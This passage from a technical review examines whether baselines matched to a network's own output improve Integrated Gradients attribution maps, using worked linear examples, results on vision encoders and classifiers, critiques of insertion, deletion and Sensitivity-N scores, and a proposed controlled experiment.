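| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.898 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

In one case, ResNet-50 still classifies an image as a goose with high confidence, although a person would see a Scottish terrier. The similarity scores come from image metrics, not human judgements, but a score of 0.990 leaves little doubt about what the picture shows.

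The match is looser than the one Akhtar and Jalwana require. The method keeps the confidence in one class from falling but lets it rise, and it does not constrain the other logits. Because the confidence can rise, its average on the path exceeds its value on the source for two of the networks.

### Nearly blank images in current encoders

Vision encoders now often replace classifiers. They turn an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and software compares embeddings by cosine similarity. *SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya et al., 2026) tested two recent encoders. OpenCLIP places images and captions in the same space, so the target can be a caption. DINOv3 learned from images alone, so the target is the average embedding of 50 photographs of a class.

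The search starts from a white image and uses no gradients. It picks one colour value of one pixel at random, replaces it with a random number, and keeps the change only if the similarity to the target rises. After 50,000 attempts, the image usually looks blank except for a few coloured dots.

| | OpenCLIP, ImageNet captions | OpenCLIP, Flickr30k captions | DINOv3, ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
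| Mean similarity, white image | 0.176 | 0.177 | −0.036 |
| Mean similarity, edited image | 0.331 | 0.351 | 0.537 |
| Mean similarity, real photographs | 0.267 | 0.340 | 0.580 |
| Values changed | 0.29% | 0.28% | 0.61% |
| Correct target ranked first of 1,000 | 94.1% | 87.6% | 85.8% |

For the ImageNet captions, 0.29 percent is about 440 of the 150,528 values. Gupta and colleagues maximise the similarity instead of aiming for a particular photograph's value, so these are not own-output matches. But on OpenCLIP, the average similarity rises past that of real photographs during the search. Stopping at that point would give an almost white baseline with the same similarity as a photograph, though the rest of its embedding could still be very different.

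### The map can show the search's own changes

If someone uses IG to explain OpenCLIP's similarity to an ImageNet caption, completeness makes the scores sum to the photograph's similarity minus the baseline's. For an average photograph, that sum is $0.267 - 0.176 = 0.09$ with the white image and $0.267 - 0.331 = -0.06$ with the edited image. The total changes sign even though the two baselines agree in more than 99 percent of their values. Some of this change is in the scores of the dots, and some may be in the scores of other pixels, because the dots alter the gradients along the path. All of it comes from the search, since the photograph is the same.

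A linear example in which the baseline's output exactly matches the input's own output shows the same problem. Suppose an image has one object pixel with weight 1 and 300 background pixels with weight 0.1 each. The object pixel has value 1 and each background pixel has value 0.5, so the output is 16. The search sets the object pixel to 0, which lowers the output by 1. It then raises 200 background pixels by 0.1 and lowers the other 100 by 0.1, which restores the output to 16. Every pixel changes by at least 0.1, so this baseline satisfies Akhtar and Jalwana's definition with δ = 0.1.

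IG gives the object a score of 1, each of the 200 raised pixels −0.01 and each of the 100 lowered pixels 0.01. The background therefore accounts for three quarters of the total absolute attribution. The background pixels have weight, so their non-zero scores are legitimate, but whether a score is positive or negative depends on which pixels the search happened to raise or lower, not on anything in the network or the photograph.

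In a photograph, such small coordinated changes may be invisible. For ResNet-50, level set traversal leaves an average root-mean-square difference of 0.008 between the target photograph and the final image, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores for the network's confidence in the goose class should sum to nearly 1 when the baseline is the untouched terrier photograph, assuming that the network gives an ordinary terrier almost no chance of being a goose. They sum to nearly 0 when the final image is the baseline, though a reader comparing the two baselines by eye would see no reason for the difference.

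Akhtar and Jalwana's signed-gradient search starts from a blurred copy of the explained image, so its baselines may keep more recognisable content than metamers generated from noise. Feather and colleagues found that other networks recognise a metamer about as well as people do, so a user can check a baseline by running several other networks on it. If only the explained network gives it the expected class, the baseline probably contains patterns peculiar to that network.

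The check would miss invariances that many networks share. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) ranks images by how strongly vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, respond when part of the image is blurred. The rankings agree moderately, with a mean correlation of 0.40 across 15 pairs of models. Pairs from different model families average 0.37, so insensitivity to real image content is partly shared across current models.

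### Equal outputs after different processing

The case for own-output matching depends on similar logits coming with similar weights inside the network. Metamers give some evidence against this. Feather and colleagues found that when activations match at one stage, those at earlier stages generally differ. The logits are the last stage, so a baseline matched there can differ at every earlier one. Feather and colleagues measured activations, not gradients, so their finding doesn't establish that the weights differ too. But in a ReLU network the pattern of active units determines the weights, so large differences in activity make different weights likely.

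*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) applies the same distinction to vision-language models. It measures how often harmless changes to an image alter the answer, and separately examines what happens inside the model when the answer stays the same. A test of matched baselines also needs both measurements.

### The path between matched inputs

The output can change along a path even when it is the same at both ends. On the straight line from $(1, 4)$ to $(4, 1)$, the output of $F = x_1 x_2$ rises from 4 to 6.25 at the midpoint, $(2.5, 2.5)$, and then falls back to 4. With $(1, 4)$ as the baseline and $(4, 1)$ as the input, the average slope along this line is 2.5 for each feature, so IG gives $(7.5, -7.5)$.

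A path along the level set gives a different answer. On the curve $x_2 = 4/x_1$, the output is 4 throughout, and the first feature's score is

$$\int_1^4 \frac{4}{x_1}\, dx_1 = 4 \ln 4 \approx 5.55$$

The second feature scores −5.55. The straight path therefore passes through outputs that neither endpoint has, which adds about 1.95 to the magnitude of each score. Checking completeness again doesn't detect the difference.

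How far real paths leave the level set depends on the method used to find the baseline. Gupta and colleagues mixed their edited images with real photographs of the same target and found that the similarity often dropped sharply in the middle, below its value at either end. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* reports a similar drop for standard adversarial images. Over 1,000 pairs, ResNet-50's median confidence was high at both ends of the straight line and near zero in between. For images found by level set traversal, it stayed high along the whole line.

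The paper partly explains why some straight paths hold the output steady. Within one linear piece, keeping one output constant rules out a single direction. A path through $n$ pieces therefore typically leaves $d - n$ directions that keep the output constant in all of them, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. This argument is much weaker when every logit must match. Keeping 1,000 logits constant rules out up to 1,000 directions per piece, so about 150 pieces could rule out all 150,528. The success of level set traversal with one class's confidence therefore does not guarantee that a straight path can hold every logit steady.

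Akhtar and Jalwana's search takes steps similar to those of a targeted attack, which suggests a collapse, but it starts from a blurred copy of the input, which may prevent one. Recording the logits at about 20 points along each path would show whether a collapse occurs, and would take little extra computation because IG already runs the network at those points.

A path can keep the output constant and still pass through inputs unlike any in the data. The curve above passes through $(2, 2)$, which is as unrealistic as $(2.5, 2.5)$ if real inputs always have one large and one small feature. The double exposures on a straight line between two photographs are also unrealistic.

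### Robust networks and a different training loss

One remedy is to train the network differently. Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training made metamers more recognisable in all five of the vision networks they first tested, while training with random changes of the same size did not. However, late-stage metamers remained harder to recognise than natural images. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, robustness and recognisability were not significantly correlated (correlation 0.31).

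Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, searched for images that differ as much as possible from a reference while one output unit keeps its activation. They measured the difference either in pixels or at a deeper stage of the network. In a test with 25 people and 12 categories, images found for an adversarially trained ResNet50 were easier to recognise than those found for a standard one. This advantage was largest when the search maximised the difference in pixels, and it shrank when the difference was maximised at deeper stages. The difference floor for matched baselines also applies to pixels, so the result with the largest advantage is the relevant one here.

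Results from level set traversal are less encouraging. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept an average confidence of 0.83 across the triangle, against 0.56 for the standard network, so its high-confidence region extended further between unrelated images. The paper also cites Tramèr and colleagues (2020), who studied a digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 87 percent under changes of limited size. By altering digits within that limit, they reduced the classifier's agreement with people to 60 percent. A user who has to explain a network already in use also can't replace it with a robust one, because the explanation would then describe the replacement.

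Jacobsen and colleagues blame the standard training loss, which gives a network no incentive to use all the evidence about a class once some of it suffices. They add a second classifier that tries to predict the class from the ignored numbers, and train the network to make that classifier fail. After this training, changing the ignored numbers altered only the style of a handwritten digit. They also trained networks on digits with an added pixel whose position revealed the class, and removed the pixel for the test. With the same architecture, the error rate was 57 percent with the standard loss and 35 percent with theirs. This evidence for the training method comes only from digits.

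### Natural-looking images and real photographs

Another option is to restrict the search and leave the network unchanged. Tausani and colleagues' search can only produce images from a generator trained on natural pictures. For 77 output units of the robust ResNet50, the resulting images differed greatly from their references, with a root-mean-square difference of about 0.70 per value on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the outputs matched poorly, as the unit's activation fell by 34 percent on average. An own-output match would need a much tighter limit on the change in activation, and the images would probably differ less.

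The generator removed the noise-like patterns that usually appear in images optimised for standard networks, but people still recognised the standard network's images less often than the robust network's. Similarly, when Feather and colleagues favoured smooth images in a metamer search for AlexNet, recognition improved, but less than with adversarial training. An image can therefore look natural without having the right content, and its natural look may hide the problem from someone who would have distrusted noise.

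Real photographs used as references have recognisable content, but how similar they are depends on the network. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) finds pairs of images in a large collection whose similarity is above 0.8 when measured with CLIP and below 0.5 with DINO, and other pairs for which the reverse is true. A user therefore has to select references with the network being explained. CLIP also encodes some pairs of real images as similar even though a person can clearly see differences, for example in the number of objects or their orientation. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) reports that one CLIP encoder scored 12.59 percent on a benchmark of such pairs. Training it to agree better with DINOv2 raised the score only to 15.56 percent.

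These pairs are useful for attribution because a person can describe how the two photographs differ. If an attribution map has scores close to zero where the photographs differ, that suggests the network ignores the difference.

### Matching activations as well

A search can also match the activations at an earlier stage, which makes the activations at all later stages match too. This addresses the problem of different processing more directly than the other remedies, but it conflicts with the difference floor, which excludes baselines that hardly differ from the input. Feather and colleagues' early-stage metamers were recognisable largely because they looked like the original. A middle stage might allow enough difference while keeping the content recognisable, but the right stage varies between networks.

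Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, match the activations of several networks, alternating between them during the search. Patterns peculiar to one network should not match the activations of the others. With a group of four convolutional networks, even late-stage metamers remained recognisable. Other networks classified these late-stage metamers with a reported average accuracy of 0.42, compared with less than 0.2 in most earlier experiments. Groups of ordinary transformers did not produce recognisable metamers, and groups of adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often misclassified. Lukas and colleagues assessed the images with networks and image metrics, so the gain for human viewers is still an inference.

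Matching several networks can also hide part of how the explained network reaches its output. If that network responds to patterns that people and other networks ignore, a search that excludes those patterns will produce a more readable but less complete map.

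## Whether evaluation scores show that matched baselines are better

A readable map can still misrepresent the network, so researchers also compare attribution methods by numerical scores. Most of the published gains for matched baselines are in insertion and deletion scores. Both tests need a baseline of their own, because removing a pixel means giving it some other value, and this baseline affects which attribution method scores best.

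### Four pixels and two replacements

Let $F = 4x_1 + 3x_2 + 2x_3 + x_4$ and let the input be $(0.4, 0.4, 0.7, 0.8)$, which has output 5. A grey image with every pixel at 0.5 also has output 5 and differs from the input by at least 0.1 in every pixel, so it is an own-output match. IG gives $(1.6, 1.2, 1.4, 0.8)$ with a black baseline and $(-0.4, -0.3, 0.4, 0.3)$ with the grey one. The black-baseline map ranks the pixels 1, 3, 2, 4 from highest to lowest score, and the grey-baseline map ranks them 3, 4, 2, 1.

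The deletion test replaces pixels in order of importance and records the output after each step. A lower average output is better. If the replaced pixels turn black, the output falls from 5 to 3.4, 2.0, 0.8 and 0 under the first ranking, an average of 1.55. Under the second, it falls to 3.6, 2.8, 1.6 and 0, an average of 2. The insertion test starts with every pixel replaced and restores them in the same order, so a higher average is better.

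| Baseline of the map | Removed pixels become | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1.55 | 3.45 | 1.90 |
| Grey, own-output match | Black | 2.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Black | Grey | 5.18 | 4.83 | −0.35 |
| Grey, own-output match | Grey | 4.63 | 5.38 | 0.75 |

Each map wins when the replacement is the same as its own baseline. This holds for every linear model. Replacing pixel $i$ with the value $r_i$ lowers the output by $s_i = w_i(x_i - r_i)$, which is exactly the IG score with baseline $r$. If $s_{(j)}$ is the drop from the pixel removed at step $j$, the outputs over all $d$ steps add up to

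$$d\,F(x) - \sum_{j=1}^{d} (d - j + 1)\, s_{(j)}$$

Drops from early removals count in more steps, so the sum is smallest when the largest drops come first. No map can score better than IG with the replacement as its baseline, although others can tie. In a deep network, IG only tends to have this advantage, because the effect of removing one pixel depends on which others are already gone.

### How much the replacement matters in practice

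Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. They tried 11 replacements for the deleted pixels, including black, mean colour, random noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled spatial frequencies. The deletion ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement. It was just as unreliable on a vision transformer, which they tested with nine replacements and 6,000 explanations.

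They also prove that the best method changes with the replacement, even for linear models. With black as the replacement, gradient times input and IG are among the best methods. For noise drawn between 0 and 1 and added to the pixel, they name the plain gradient as best, but this result has the wrong sign. Such noise raises a pixel by ½ on average, so the deletion score is lowest when the pixels with the smallest weights come first, the reverse of the gradient's order. The best method still changes with the replacement, because with this noise the best order depends only on the weights and not on the pixel values.

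The insertion ranking was much more stable on ResNet50, but Picard and colleagues do not take this as a sign of quality. At each step, they measured how far the image was from the nearest training image in the network's features. About 80 percent of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from images that still resembled it. They infer that a map scores well on insertion if it quickly makes the image resemble the training data again, whatever replacement is used. On the vision transformer, even the insertion ranking shifted somewhat.

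Picard and colleagues tested the insertion score minus the deletion score with 10 replacements and 12 methods, and found it as unstable as the two scores it combines. Akhtar and Jalwana report this same measure.

Picard and colleagues propose making a replacement image for each network. They search for an image that sets all activations in the second-to-last layer to zero, so that the logits equal the final layer's biases. If those biases are nearly equal, the network's output is close to neutral. To keep the image fairly natural, they fix the strength of each spatial frequency at the data set's average and adjust only the phases. The image balances removing information and staying near the training data better than the other replacements do, but they don't show that using it ranks attribution methods more accurately.

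Evaluators also want the replacement to be independent of the explained image. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. An image generator that fills in the removed background will paint more snow, restoring the evidence that the evaluator removed. A baseline matched to the image's own output would be an even worse replacement, because an image made entirely of replaced pixels would still produce the original logits. In the table, the deletion curve for grey starts and ends at 5.

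Evaluators therefore have good reason not to use an own-output match as the replacement, so maps based on one are unlikely to get the advantage that IG gets when baseline and replacement coincide. This makes the published gains somewhat more impressive. But Akhtar and Jalwana start their search from a blurred copy, so a test that fills removed pixels from a blurred copy would give their maps part of that advantage. They do not state in the main text which replacement they used. They also call such metrics disputed, and present their results as support for the theory, not as a claim to the best performance.

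### Sensitivity-N and the wrong comparison

Akhtar and Jalwana also report gains on Sensitivity-N, a test from Ancona and colleagues. For any group $S$ of pixels, it compares the two sides of

$$\sum_{i \in S} a_i = F(x) - F(x_{S=0})$$

where $x_{S=0}$ is the input with the pixels in $S$ set to zero. They varied the size of the group from 1 to 90 percent of the features and calculated the correlation between the summed attributions and the changes in output.

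In the four-pixel example, the black-baseline map satisfies the equation for every group, so its correlation is 1. The scores from the matched grey baseline sum to zero over all four pixels, although setting those pixels to zero lowers the output by 5. Among groups of the same size, whether one, two or three pixels, the correlation between these scores and the output changes is −0.48. The scores are still correct for the grey baseline. If the evaluator set pixels to grey instead of zero, the correlation would be 1 for the grey-baseline map and −0.48 for the black-baseline map.

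The correlation depends on whether the scores rank groups of pixels in the same order as setting those pixels to zero would, not on whether the scores sum to zero. For example, subtracting 1.25 from each black-baseline score gives $(0.35, -0.05, 0.15, -0.45)$, which sums to zero but still has a correlation of 1, because every group of a given size shifts by the same amount. The scores from Akhtar and Jalwana's method also need not sum to zero, because the method uses a gradient filter.

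In a linear network, no map could score higher on this test than the one from IG with a zero baseline. The matched-baseline maps' higher correlations on real networks must therefore come from nonlinearity, since IG brightens all the pixels together along its path, whereas the test sets only some of them to zero. These correlations show that the matched-baseline maps generally predict the effect of zeroing pixels better than zero-baseline IG does, but not that they accurately describe the difference between the input and the matched baseline. Checking that would require replacing each group of pixels with the matched baseline's own values.

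### Choosing the baseline by its score

Because the baseline strongly affects the scores, some researchers use the scores to choose the baseline. In *BEE* (Baseline Exploration-Exploitation), Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2025) consider five types of baseline: constant values, a blurred copy, uniform noise, noise centred on the input, and training data. None of these is selected according to the network's output. BEE first uses 5,000 training images to learn which types tend to give high-scoring maps for a given kind of image and metric. For a new image, it draws eight baselines, makes a map from each, and keeps the map with the best score. It integrates over activations in the last convolutional or attention layer, not over pixels.

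The table shows results on the ImageNet validation images, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | ResNet101, insertion | ResNet101, deletion | ViT-B, insertion | ViT-B, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best competing method | 48.14 | 13.18 | 49.31 | 12.89 |
| BEE | 51.15 | 11.19 | 51.13 | 10.94 |
| BEE, still learning on each test image | 51.73 | 10.42 | 51.36 | 10.76 |

Barkan and colleagues ran this procedure separately for each metric, so the insertion and deletion figures can come from different maps of the same image. On ResNet101, noise centred on the input's activations most often gave the best insertion score, in 41 percent of cases, while uniform noise gave the best deletion score in 51 percent.

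Choosing a map by its score on a metric and then reporting that score is circular as evidence that the explanations are better. Even if eight maps were equally good and their scores differed only by random noise, the best of the eight would average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, and the competing methods had only one map each. Choosing this way is still a valid way to get high scores, because a user can calculate the metrics for any new image and the selected map has the reported score.

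As a partial control, Barkan and colleagues test a version of BEE that draws baselines equally from all five types and also keeps its best map. It did significantly worse than BEE with the same number of draws, so learning which baselines to try helps beyond just having many attempts. However, BEE still learns to score well on the metric. They also report that the trends held when they masked pixels with values other than black. A stronger test would select maps by insertion with one replacement value and report deletion with another.

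Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Integrated Gradients for Feature Attribution*, take a weighted average over several baselines. For each baseline, they compute an IG map and count how many pixels they have to mask, most important first, before the output falls to half. The baseline's weight is inversely proportional to this count.

In the four-pixel example with black masking, the output has to fall to 2.5. This takes two masked pixels with the black-baseline map and three with the grey-baseline map, so the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The combined scores are $(0.8, 0.6, 1.0, 0.6)$, which sum to 3 because the weighted average output of the baselines is now 2. The weights therefore change both the total of the scores and how it is divided among the pixels. With grey masking, neither map brings the output below 4.3, so there is no pixel count from which to calculate weights.

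Tran and colleagues compared this method with Expected Gradients on six networks. On ResNet50, the deletion score fell from 0.045 to 0.029, an improvement of 35 percent. But the count that determines the weights is one point on the deletion curve, so a better deletion score is close to what the method optimises. Their other measure, overlap with the outline of the object in the picture, plays no part in the weighting. It improved from 0.390 to 0.447 on ResNet50, and by 7 to 17 percent across the networks. (They print 15 percent for VGG19, but their own scores of 0.427 and 0.457 give 7.)

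The overlap results are more independent evidence, but they assume that the network bases its decision on the object. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained small convolutional networks on images of shapes against textured backgrounds. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, IG placed 95 percent of its attribution on or just around the shape. When particular shapes tended to appear with particular backgrounds, the networks learned to use the background, and that share fell to 53 percent. The lower overlap was appropriate because the background affected the predictions.

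### Tests with known answers

The image test is part of a benchmark in which Lee and colleagues also build networks by hand, so that they know how each input affects the output. For these networks, they compare attribution scores directly with the known effects, without ranking or removing pixels.

Some of the known answers do not depend on the choice of baseline. In one model, certain features add the same amount to every logit, so they do not affect the class probabilities and should score zero when those probabilities are being explained. IG had an error of 0 on this test, while DeepLIFT, a related attribution method, had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced DeepLIFT's error to a normalisation step that a popular software library applies in the wrong place. The error fell to zero when they explained the logits and applied the normalisation there. An implementation of a matched-baseline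 method should pass the same kind of check, because a feature without influence should score zero under any baseline.

Most of the other answers are relative to an all-zero baseline. For a weighted sum, the correct score of each feature is its weight times its value, which is what IG gives with a zero baseline. In the four-pixel example, the grey match would then have a mean squared error of 1.875, even though its scores are correct for the grey baseline. Recalculating the correct answers for grey would bring the error to zero, but any other baseline would also have zero error against answers calculated for it. The test can therefore show whether a method calculates scores correctly for a given baseline, but not whether that baseline is the right one.

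Even after fixing the baseline, the evaluator may need a further convention. One of the models contains pairs of features in which the second can cancel the first. Suppose the first feature contributes 6 to the output when the second is 0, and nothing when the second is 1. With both features at zero, the output is also 0. The zero baseline is therefore an own-output match for any input in which the cancellation is active, and the scores have to sum to zero. Several answers do:

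| Answer | Score of the first feature | Score of the cancelling feature |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's correct answer | 6 | −6 |
| Shapley value | 3 | −3 |
| IG on the handmade network | 0 | 0 |

Lee and colleagues define the correct answer by removing the cancelling feature first and the other feature second, whereas the Shapley value averages over both orders. IG gives both features zero because the cancellation keeps the gradients at zero along the whole path. In the benchmark, IG's mean squared error was 0.175, compared with 0.055 for a Shapley method, but part of this gap reflects the chosen order of removal. IG's zeros are still a useful warning about own-output matches, because they hide two strong, offsetting influences that a same-output comparison should reveal.

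The benchmark's AND and OR models use yet another reference. If the output is true, every feature in the reference is false, and if the output is false, every feature is true. The reference always has the opposite output, so these tests favor counterfactual comparisons, and a method that keeps the output fixed cannot reproduce the expected attributions.

A handmade network could also test the original argument for matched baselines, which concerns the weights at the input. In another of the benchmark's models, a category determines the weight of a numerical feature. For example, the weight could be 2 in category 0 and 5 in category 1. An input with the value 3 in category 0 then contributes 6, as does a baseline with the value 1.2 in category 1. If only categories 0 and 1 are valid, the difference floor forces the category to change, so the baseline always uses the other weight. Dividing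 each IG score for the numerical feature by the feature's change from baseline to input gives the average slope along the path, which the evaluator could compare with the known weight of 2. This check is fair to every baseline because the correct answer describes the network at the input.

### A fair test of matching

None of these results isolates the effect of equal outputs. A compact version of the control runs suggested for Akhtar and Jalwana's ablation would make three baselines for each image from the same blurred copy, all with the same difference floor:

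| Baseline | What the search aims for |
|---|---|
| Blurred | Nothing; it only applies the floor |
| Wrong target | The logits of another, randomly chosen image |
| Matched | The logits of the explained image |

The wrong-target search would use the same step size and number of rounds as the matched search. It is a stricter control than random steps because it also produces the coordinated pixel changes that come from following gradients. The experimenters should check that the two baselines end up about equally far from the input, pixel by pixel. They should also discard the images for which the matched search fails, or report them separately.

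The experimenters would then run plain IG with each of the three baselines, using the same evenly spaced points on a straight line and no gradient filter. To avoid selecting a method by the metric they report, they should decide in advance whether to rank pixels by signed or absolute scores, and choose the blur width and the floor on separate images.

Researchers could evaluate the maps by replacing removed pixels in turn with black, the mean colour, a blurred copy, uniform noise and the zero-activation image from Picard and colleagues. They should report insertion and deletion scores separately for each replacement. A version of Sensitivity-N that replaces groups of pixels with values from each map's own baseline would also test the map against the baseline used to compute it.

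The main result would be the difference in score between the matched and wrong-target baselines on the same image. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, about 800 images are enough to detect an average difference of 0.01 four times out of five. If the matched baseline scored higher only when removed pixels were blurred, that would suggest its advantage comes from resembling the replacement. If the wrong-target baseline did just as well under every replacement, equal outputs could not be the cause of the published gains. A higher score for the matched baseline under every replacement would be good evidence for matching. Running the experiment on both ReLU networks and vision transformers would show whether the benefit depends on the network being exactly piecewise linear.
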